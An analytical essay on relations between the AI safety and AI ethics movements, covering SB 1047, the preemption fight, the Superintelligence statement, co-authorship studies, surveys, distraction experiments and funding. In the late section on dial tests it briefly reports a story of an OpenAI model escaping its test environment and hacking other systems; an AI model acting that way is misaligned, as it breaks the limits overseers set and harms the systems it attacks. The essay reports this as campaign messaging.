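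One reader answered that it does matter whether AI will become very powerful. If it never will, its harms are smaller and its benefits may outweigh them, just as wind farms can be worth building although they kill birds. This is a good objection to a ban but a much weaker one to stricter rules, because governments regulate wind farms too. Another reader feared that members of a coalition would stop saying true things that their allies found weird. That seems a real problem for a movement whose main claim sounds weird to nearly everyone.

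Bristow and colleagues offer a way to work with people whose philosophy you reject. They borrow the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and particular conceptions of it. Nearly everyone wants justice, but people disagree about what it requires. Similarly, someone can support AI safety without accepting a conception of it in which AGI is humanity's destiny. They suggest identifying which parts of the safety agenda depend on TESCREAL ideas and working on better versions of the rest.

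Torres's evidence matters more for some proposals than for others. A test for whether a model helps people make weapons doesn't depend on anyone's plans for space. A pause is harder to separate from people's hopes for the future, because those who hope to become posthuman and those who hope posthumans never exist mean different things by "until it is safe."

### Five policies compared

Much of the argument treats "working together" as one decision, but the two sides are much closer on some policies than on others.

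| Policy | Same measure? | Same reason? | Same condition for ending it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt | Partly; many ethics critics would rather regulate products | No: loss of control, or corporate power and exploitation | No: proven safety, public oversight, or never |
| Limits on data centres | Partly; safety campaigners care most about those used for training | No: dangerous models, or energy use and pollution | No: reliable inspection, or an end to the local harm |
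| Liability | Yes, in outline | Mostly: companies should answer for the harm they cause | Yes: both would make it permanent |
| Audits | Yes, though not on what to test | Partly: both distrust companies' own assurances | Yes for the audits; no on what passing one should allow |
| Copyright rules | No; many safety campaigners are indifferent or opposed | No: consent and pay, or at most slower training | No: creators' consent, or none proposed |

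Support for the same measure can easily hide different aims, as the case of data centres shows. Sanders proposed a moratorium on building new data centres, and in a video defending it he quoted the 2023 pause letter's demand that governments "institute a moratorium". *williamkiely's Shortform* on LessWrong pointed out that the letter's signatories had asked for a moratorium on training powerful models instead. A company could comply with Sanders's moratorium and still train its next model in its existing data centres.

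Limits on construction may also matter less to safety as models become more efficient. Konstantinou notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a dangerous system might one day fit in a building too small for anyone to notice. Stopping it might require surveillance that few civil liberties campaigners could accept. Safety campaigners could accept a large data centre if inspectors controlled what ran there, but inspections would not help neighbours worried about water or the price of electricity.

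Liability is easier to agree on. If a company had to pay for a false facial recognition match, Robert Williams would have a claim and the company would have a reason to be careful. Safety campaigners also want companies to be careful, but liability could not be enforced after human extinction, so they would need to add measures that take effect earlier, such as compulsory insurance or penalties for near misses. Ethics campaigners could accept either measure without believing in superintelligence.

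Audits look like the best place for safety and ethics activists to start working together. One team can test a model for racial bias while another checks whether it deceives its operators, and both need access that companies are reluctant to give. People from both camps have already signed a letter asking for legal protection for independent evaluators. They would disagree more if passing an audit gave a company permission to continue. A safety campaigner might let the company resume training once its model had passed, while Gebru and Torres argue that no test can certify a system with no defined purpose. Legislators could postpone that dispute by requiring audits without promising anything to the companies that pass.

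The two sides have the least in common on copyright. Training a superintelligence entirely on licensed books would satisfy the writers whose books were used, but Yudkowsky would still fear the result. Matrice thinks strict copyright rules could make things worse, because the biggest companies can afford deals with the big rights holders, while independent research groups such as EleutherAI depend on open datasets. Other safety campaigners might welcome anything that makes training slower and more expensive.

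A trade would therefore make more sense than looking for shared reasons. Artists could support a training halt, and safety campaigners could support a rule that companies need consent to train on people's work. Each group would get a policy it badly wants by backing one it doesn't much mind. But one would probably become law before the other, and an artist who had read Torres's review might reasonably ask for the consent rule to come first.

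## Cooperation on laws and statements, 2023 to 2025

Safety campaigners made a trade of this sort in California in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) had three sponsoring organisations. The Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice, a youth group, wanted companies to guard against AI catastrophes. Economic Security California Action, a progressive non-profit, wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster where academics could train models without having to please investors. A deal apparently put both sets of demands into one bill, according to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the Rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten that draws on anonymous accounts from the bill's supporters. The deal required negotiation, while many of the bill's later supporters only had to endorse it.

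SB 1047 was a much more modest proposal than the 2023 pause letter. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have to test whether such a model could help someone attack infrastructure or make weapons of mass destruction, and be able to shut it down in an emergency. They could be liable if they caused a disaster without taking proper precautions. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, reported that a disaster meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Wiener and two of the sponsors told Lovely that they focused far more on such catastrophes than on extinction, so people could support the bill without believing in superintelligence.

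The bill also protected employees who told the state about dangers, which people in both camps had reason to want. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) recounts that Google employees spoke out for whistleblowers in 2021, after Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google made a similar appeal. One of them was Kokotajlo, who thought advanced AI could contribute to human extinction. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who helped add these protections to SB 1047, also wrote that year's main bill against discriminatory AI.

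### Actors and feminists

In September 2024, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, which helps to elect progressive women, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) describes their letters. SAG-AFTRA had gone on strike in 2023 partly over digital copies of performers. Its leaders wrote about deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses, but backed a bill about cyberattacks and bioweapons as "a measured first step". NOW's president, Christian Nunes, argued that the dangers experts warned of would fall hardest on vulnerable groups, including women, and saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech accountable. Fund Her argued on safety grounds that it would be too late for guardrails once someone had built an "independent thinking AI".

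More than 120 actors and producers signed their own letter, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, wrote in *What Comes After SB 1047?* that Encode had recruited the actors, and that some of them supported the bill even though they dismissed the possibility of an AI catastrophe. Ball meant this as criticism, but Encode's recruiting is better evidence of joint work than a list of endorsements would be.

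Some organisations sent Newsom a single letter asking him to sign both SB 1047, which safety campaigners wanted, and AB 2013, which required companies to disclose information about their training data. He signed AB 2013 but vetoed SB 1047.

### What ethics researchers wanted instead

Alex Hanna of DAIR was unimpressed with SB 1047 and told CalMatters (2024) that legislators had focused too much on existential risk and not enough on discrimination. She would have preferred that they consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, and she wanted government standards for potentially discriminatory technology that contractors use. Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 2930, came closer to her priorities. It would have banned discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance and health care, with a $25,000 fine per violation. A Senate committee narrowed it to employment, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew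 it.

Wiener had defended his bill's narrow scope in July by pointing to other bills on discrimination and deepfakes, and told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that "you can't do everything in one bill". That was a fair answer until the discrimination bill, AB 2930, failed. SB 1047 probably wasn't the cause. The big technology companies lobbied against both bills, but AB 2930 would also have restricted businesses that merely use AI, which SB 1047 would not, and nearly 100 companies from other industries opposed it, including Pfizer, the insurer Blue Shield and the dating company Bumble. Bills about present harms will often face such broad opposition, because the harms come from ordinary businesses across the economy.

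Other people who worked on present harms were friendlier to SB 1047. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for the discrimination bill, AB 2930, complained of "gaping holes" in California's rules but called the passage of Wiener's bill important progress. Consumer Watchdog supported SB 1047 and also followed AB 2930. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source AI company Hugging Face, agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable, but he thought the bill's drafting overlooked the public bodies and groups of researchers that also train models. An amendment could have met his objection, unlike Hanna's.

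### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes his complaint that the bill didn't consider "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments" and would apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions. His complaint sounds like the preference for regulating products that Kapoor and Narayanan had expressed in 2023, but the ethics critics had little to do with the veto. The bill's powerful opponents were Google, Meta, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House.

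Groups that had never been close reacted to the veto in much the same way. Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, called it "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" in *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024). In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the companies believed they should "be accountable to no one". Accountable Tech had already run a petition for the bill, and more than 7,000 people signed the petition, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on EA's forum. Even so, the similar statements don't prove that the groups planned them together.

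Some safety people began to consider a larger alliance. Rob Wiblin, a host of the effective altruist podcast 80,000 Hours, asked whether they should join a "popular front" behind one big bill that also dealt with the concerns of unions, actors and AI ethics. Ball urged them not to form an "unholy alliance with the unions and the misinformation crusaders", and proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces that technology enthusiasts could accept. The Astral Codex Ten post was open to allies on the left. Its author had assumed that socialists would never accept people like him, but noticed sympathetic articles in the socialist magazines Jacobin and Current Affairs. He suggested that the left had sincerely believed safety people were industry stooges, and stopped believing it when they opposed Silicon Valley over SB 1047.

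The Jacobin article is weak evidence for this because Lovely, who wrote it, is an effective altruist, as the post acknowledges. Current Affairs, which had published Torres's 2021 essay against longtermism, is a better example. But its editor, Nathan Robinson, said he changed his mind because he had used the new AI systems and found them "very powerful". That suggests disagreement about what AI can do divided people at least as much as suspicion of motives did.

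In 2025 Wiener tried again with SB 53. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the new bill dropped liability and instead required large developers to publish safety policies and follow them. A California Assembly analysis lists civil society groups, unions, safety groups and Anthropic among its supporters, and records that amendments had reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A fine of that size would probably matter little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Newsom signed the bill that September.

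### The federal ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a provision in a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. It threatened both Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and any successor to SB 1047, so both camps had reason to oppose it.

On 19 May more than 140 organisations sent House leaders a letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signatories included DAIR and Data & Society, which both study technology's effects on society, as well as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group that works with the safety side. Eight months earlier, Hanna had criticised a bill that Encode sponsored. The signatories warned about unfair rents, chatbots that encourage children to hurt themselves, biased medical decisions, deepfakes and biological weapons.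 They said they would disagree about other parts of the budget but wrote that "when it comes to this provision, we are united".

Demand Progress, which organised the letter, is a progressive campaign group that belongs to neither camp. That probably helped, since Gebru's institute, DAIR, could sign without accepting an invitation from the safety movement. The letter isn't evidence that DAIR and Encode ever spoke to each other, because each only had to agree to Demand Progress's request.

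Evidence of coordination is stronger elsewhere in the campaign, but it mostly involves groups concerned with children. Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance joined Common Sense Media in leading 77 organisations against the ban (Common Sense Media, 2025). Encode, ARI, Common Sense and Mothers Against Media Addiction also helped organise a letter from state lawmakers of both parties, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. MacKenzie, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, puts the number of lawmakers at 260 and adds that ARI helped bring together more than 130 advocacy groups, collected over 25,000 voter petitions and held a press conference with Republican state legislators. None of these accounts names an AI ethics institute as an organiser.

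Other opponents of the moratorium made their case separately. The *Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate* from the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, pointed out that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by facial recognition were Black. Its signatories disagreed about some of the state bills they were defending, but they only had to agree that states should be free to pass them. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee published a page called *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. A campaign for a new law would have more trouble accommodating such differences, because people with different reasons for wanting a law tend to want different drafts.

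At the end of June, the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn offered a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and made exceptions for child safety and for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices from AI imitation. The offer could have split the opposition if parents and musicians had accepted it. But the coalition of more than 130 groups rejected it, arguing that the exceptions wouldn't cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The coalition included the Future of Life Institute, Data & Society, music organisations, the NAACP and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

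Blackburn abandoned the compromise within a day or so. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban by adopting an amendment she sponsored with Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

The victory was harder than the margin suggests. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn hadn't backed out, and that he blamed "outside interests" for its failure. The campaigners were only some of those interests. Public Citizen, a consumer group, also credits conservative governors and 40 state attorneys general, and a Republican senator had more reason to listen to them than to DAIR.

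Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried again in November, this time through the annual defence bill. More than 250 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). DAIR, Data & Society and Encode signed again, and the AI Now Institute, SAG-AFTRA and the Alliance for Secure AI joined them. Congress left the ban out, but in June 2026 the same organisers were collecting signatures against another bill, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

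Cathy Rogers, a researcher on social movements, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate campaigners can disagree about tactics because they share one goal, to slow and reverse global warming. She wondered whether AI safety and AI ethics groups could ever agree on such a goal. They were able to oppose the ban on state AI laws without one, because blocking it left each group free to pursue its own laws.

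### The Statement on Superintelligence

A common demand about superintelligence itself was harder to write. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". In a short introduction, the organisers listed the concerns behind it, with people losing their economic role and power first, then civil liberties, dignity and national security, and extinction last.

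This appeal was broader than the institute's 2023 letter and attracted broader support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Bengio, Wozniak and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, with five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. More than 800 people had signed at the launch, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

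The press reports named royalty, politicians and computer scientists as signatories, but nobody known mainly for AI ethics research. Ethics researchers may not have been asked to sign, so their absence doesn't establish a boycott. Still, Bender and Hanna's objections to extinction warnings would apply to the statement too, and its phrase "safely and controllably" is close to the condition in MIRI's footnote that Torres had objected to. According to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, Stuart Russell, who signed, said the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but simply a request for adequate safety measures. That may have reassured moderates, but it would have confirmed Torres's suspicion that the signatories wanted superintelligence later.

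The demand for public consent did more to address the ethics side's concerns about concentrated power, because it meant scientists couldn't lift the prohibition on their own. But the organisers didn't define "strong public buy-in" or say who would measure it. This vagueness made it easier for Bannon and Rice to sign the same statement, but would make the statement hard to turn into law. No government has adopted the prohibition.

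### Torres, Remmelt Ellen and Stop AI

A few people did form ties between the two camps. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, a training programme for safety researchers, is a friend of Torres and favours an alliance with people who work on fairness and bias, according to another participant in the safety movement's online debates. Ellen's position is unusual, and others in those debates would rather ally with national conservatives, who have more power in Washington. The movement would still face Torres's criticism of transhumanism, however, since some of those conservatives also condemn it, as an affront to God.

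Torres's closest link to a campaign against AGI was with Stop AI, a protest group that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded in 2024. PauseAI's leaders had not let the two men take illegal direct action, according to PauseAI's account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Torres appeared on the first episode of Stop AI's podcast and posted a photo of themself in its T-shirt. Like most safety campaigners, the group fears extinction, but it wants AGI banned permanently. Torres's main reason for refusing to work with MIRI, the question of what a pause is for, therefore doesn't apply to Stop AI.

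The group was also as hostile to the safety establishment as Torres was. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the chair of the trust that helps govern Anthropic a murderer. Another shouted at an event with Bengio in April, and the group criticised Yudkowsky online. The alliance was therefore between a critic of the safety movement and dissidents within it, and it did little to bring the wider safety and ethics camps together.

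Groups that agree on a demand can also disagree about how to protest. Stop AI's members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, while PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone linked to Stop AI. The group alleged that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies, and both Stop AI and Torres denounced him. Earlier that year, Torres had predicted that people in the safety community might start talking about using force, and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. PauseAI US, which had helped organise a protest with the accused man in 2024, said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded.

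## Studies of the divide and of the distraction argument

Until 2025, people who described the split between AI safety and AI ethics relied mostly on open letters, arguments on Twitter and their own experience. Since then, researchers have counted papers and co-authors on each side, surveyed experts, and run experiments on whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. Almost all of this work is about academics or the general public, not activists, so readers can only infer from it why campaigns fail to combine.

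### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps co-authorship at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't really about either subject, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of matching terms. On this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 mixed.

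They scored authors in the same way and examined the 4,564 who had written at least two of the papers. Of the collaborations they counted, 83.1% were between two people from the same camp, well above the figure of about half expected if purely safety and purely ethics authors had picked partners at random.

The divide is probably smaller than 83.1% suggests, though, because 2,328 of those authors, or 51%, were mixed. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%), which combine to exactly 83.1% if the calculation has no third group. They therefore seem to have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a camp. If they dropped the mixed authors, the headline figure omits the people who cross between the camps most often.

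The study's other main claim is that a handful of people connect the two networks. Two researchers may be linked by a chain in which each person has written a paper with the next. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appear in 58.0% of the shortest chains between the camps, and the top 5% appear in 88.1%. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still appeared in 52.9% and the top 5% in 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in AI write papers with a great many others.

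Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors can do so. By this measure, an ethics researcher is slightly closer to a typical safety researcher than to another typical ethics researcher. Ethics research seems to be scattered, and some of the distance between the camps probably has nothing to do with safety.

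Separate co-authorship doesn't prove hostility, since fields on good terms, such as cardiology and dermatology, also seldom publish together. The list of safety terms also included "jailbreaking", "explainability" and "testing", so many of the researchers counted as "safety" authors may never have considered extinction or posthumans.

Roytburg and Miller propose remedies that make sense for researchers, such as joint conference tracks and benchmarks that check whether a model both resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly. Activists can cooperate without writing papers together. In 2025, DAIR and Encode signed the same letter opposing the federal ban on state AI laws, which a co-authorship map would not show. Researchers who work across both fields could still help a campaign that needs an expert witness both sides would trust.

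### Four ways of treating the other camp

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted papers mainly by source. Their ethics collection is 1,770 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no comparable conference, so they took 1,780 papers from an earlier review and from 35 labs and institutes, including Anthropic, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, along with some individual researchers. This sample is closer to the movement that Gebru and Torres criticise than one based on a list of technical terms. They then classified how each paper treats the tension between the fields.

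| Mode | What it means | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | 32 |
| Disengagement | Staying out of the disagreement | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledging the other side's concerns but pursuing a separate agenda | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Setting out the disagreements and looking for joint work | 59 |

A language model sorted the papers by scoring each one on how directly it deals with the tension and how far it combines the two fields. As a check, the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves. Agreement was mediocre at first, at 0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then read the model's explanations wherever their scores differed and changed their own scores when the explanations convinced them, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures are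 weaker evidence of the model's accuracy because its explanations had influenced the researchers' scores. The counts in the table are best treated as approximate.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but they put a paper in that category if it scores low on both scales. A researcher who writes about the inner workings of a neural network without mentioning racial bias hasn't refused to discuss the tension. The 95.4% figure mostly reflects researchers working on their own topics.

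Open confrontation appears in fewer than 1% of papers, and 26 of the 32 cases come from the ethics side. Among ethics papers that mention AI safety, 5.5% confront it, while 0.9% of safety papers that mention ethics confront ethics. This fits Häggström's impression that the ethics camp makes most of the calls for the other side to be quiet. But 60% of safety papers never mention ethics, and most of the rest mention it only in passing. An ethics researcher could reasonably find being ignored in this way as dismissive as being argued against.

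The collection excludes blog posts and social media, where much of the fighting takes place. It omits Gebru's Wired article, Torres's essays and everything on LessWrong. An activist who joined a coalition expecting one colleague in a hundred to be hostile could find many more.

The two fields share more problems than their reputations suggest. Researchers in both worry about opaque models, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use, although they often want different things from the same work. Ethics researchers, for example, ask whether someone turned down by an opaque model can find out why and do something about it, while safety researchers want to know what is happening inside the model so that they can monitor and control it.

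The fields overlap most directly on human values. Some bridging papers apply a safety technique, such as training a model on people's preferences, to the ethical question of whose preferences should count. Confrontation papers address human values about as often, and express doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target. The fields hardly overlap on defending models against attack, a topic in a fifth of the disengaged papers but in none of the 59 bridging papers.

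Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest five openings for joint research:

- working out what tests of AI systems can and can't establish;
- finding out where one side's safeguards undermine the other's, as when filters for toxic speech turn out to be biased against marginalised groups;
- deciding how openly developers should release powerful models;
- studying what happens when many AI systems interact, which only six of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group discuss across the two fields;
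- bringing public oversight into the race between developers.

Campaigners have the most to gain from the last of these. Public oversight, including audits and incident reports, comes up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that try to bridge the divide, but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that do. It also comes up in seven of the 26 ethics papers in the confrontation group. The numbers are small, but this suggests that ethics researchers who care about oversight tend to write about it while attacking the safety side, even though audits are among the policies on which the two camps agree most.

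A second language model classified the positions on particular risks and remedies in those 163 papers, marking about 71% as endorsements, 26% as qualified support, and only 1.4% as rejections. Nobody checked this coding independently. If it is roughly right, disagreement in the papers that engage with the other side is more about how to describe the danger than about what to do about it, which is encouraging for anyone drafting a joint demand.

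### Other explanations for the gap

Neither study tests whether the TESCREAL critique keeps people apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that longtermism and some forms of transhumanism may contribute to the divide, and that private funding and lobbying may be among the main causes of confrontation, but they exclude all of these from their study. Comparing papers from before and after March 2023, when Gebru and Torres began using the acronym, wouldn't isolate the critique's effect, because ChatGPT and the pause letter appeared at almost the same time. A better test would show activists the same petition from two organisers, only one of whom has written in favour of posthumans, and compare the number of signatures. No published study appears to have done this.

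Ignorance could explain some of the gap without anyone having bad motives. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with basic safety concepts. This result doesn't show that reading about safety makes people worry, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about it.

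Most AI researchers don't fit clearly into either camp. In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the safety movement, but bias, the issue most associated with AI ethics, got only 4.5%, and alignment and control got 4.0%. Because respondents could give only one answer, the results can't show how many consider extinction a serious danger but worry more about something else.

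The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues has become part of the dispute. They criticise a 2023 survey that asked researchers for the probability of human extinction, because it left no room for other ways of thinking about risk. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, defends it in an *FAQ* and puts the newer survey's response rate at 4%, against 15% for its own. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures for the newer survey are correct, because 7.6% of the 99,516 people invited started it, but the analysis uses only 4,260 responses, or about 4%. With so few responses, either camp can suspect that its own members are underrepresented.

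Results are more mixed when experts can choose three risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks most concerned them over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8%, followed by centralised power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems got 21.6%. Centralised power is a standard complaint of the ethics side and dangerous capabilities are a standard safety concern. They are less than two percentage points apart, so an alliance that campaigned on both would look quite ordinary to these experts.

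### What five headlines did to people's worries

Ethics critics pressed the distraction argument hard in 2023. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) separate it into several parts, such as the claims that talk of extinction might increase hype and investment or lead companies to steer public discussion towards the future. For each, they ask whether the effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it stops anyone from dealing with present harms. They doubt several of these links. For example, companies' recent statements show plenty of concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

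Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a simpler version of the distraction argument, in which reading about extinction makes a person care less about AI's other harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, and the likelihood and impact of those outcomes.

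The extinction headlines worked, in that they raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on views of present harms was much less clear:

| View of present harms | First test | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not significant after correction | Up 0.07, not significant |
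| Their impact would be large (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, borderline after correction | Up 0.11, not significant |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 points looks like distraction, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

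The headlines in the Zurich experiments increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, so the weakness of a few headlines can't fully explain the second result. It may still be part of the explanation. In a March 2024 experiment described by UC Merced, researchers told people that AI capable of replacing many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and those who heard the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who heard later ones. Years of headlines like those in the Zurich experiments might also reduce concern about present harms, even though five did not. Nobody outside the Zurich team seems to have repeated its experiments.

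A more serious limit is that participants rated each danger separately, so they could worry about both without having to choose. Senate hearing time and newspaper front-page space are limited, and talk of extinction could leave less of them for other issues even if no reader stopped caring about bias. To test this, researchers would have to count hearings or front-page stories before and after a wave of warnings, and estimate what would have filled them otherwise.

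Some safety supporters have overlooked this. On LessWrong, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding and regulators' attention. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* than in the title of the paper on the experiments, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

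The experiments weaken one common reason for safety and ethics activists to stay apart. A leaflet about extinction is unlikely to make its readers lose interest in a campaign against facial recognition. Safety campaigners also have a selfish reason to talk about present harms. When Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children were the most motivating and those about extinction the least.

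In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on dials as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules worked with every group. The story began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to prove much, but this is some evidence against the fear that talking about present harms makes the safety message less clear. Although the story needs material from both camps, either camp could tell it without the other.

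### The money on each side

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building the field. The funder expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed as much as in all of 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the total listed for 2025. The 2026 total counts some money twice because funders give through one another, and many of the figures are guesses.

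The nearest equivalent on the other side is Humanity AI, in which ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, have pledged $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* shows that the money must also cover the arts, education, labour, democracy and security. The first grants came to just over $18 million, of which $3 million went to a project led by Data & Society to give communities a say in how AI is used, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026) lists AI Now and DAIR among the groups that received $500,000 each. Coefficient Giving's largest listed grant, $160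 million to the organisation Resolution, is 320 times as big as DAIR's.

These totals leave out university salaries and most public money, so they don't measure the full size of either field. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post on the field's history, found that government money for AI safety overtook philanthropy in about 2023. It also found that scientific interest in interpretability was about 37 times what its grants would predict, which suggests that the totals are a poor guide to attention as well.

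A gap in funding doesn't prove distraction either, unless ethics groups would otherwise have received the safety money. Coefficient Giving has about a dozen causes, and if it lost interest in AI catastrophe, I'd expect it to spend more on the others before it funded DAIR. The best evidence of displacement would be a foundation that cut its grants for work on discrimination to pay for work on extinction, and none of these totals can show whether any foundation did that.

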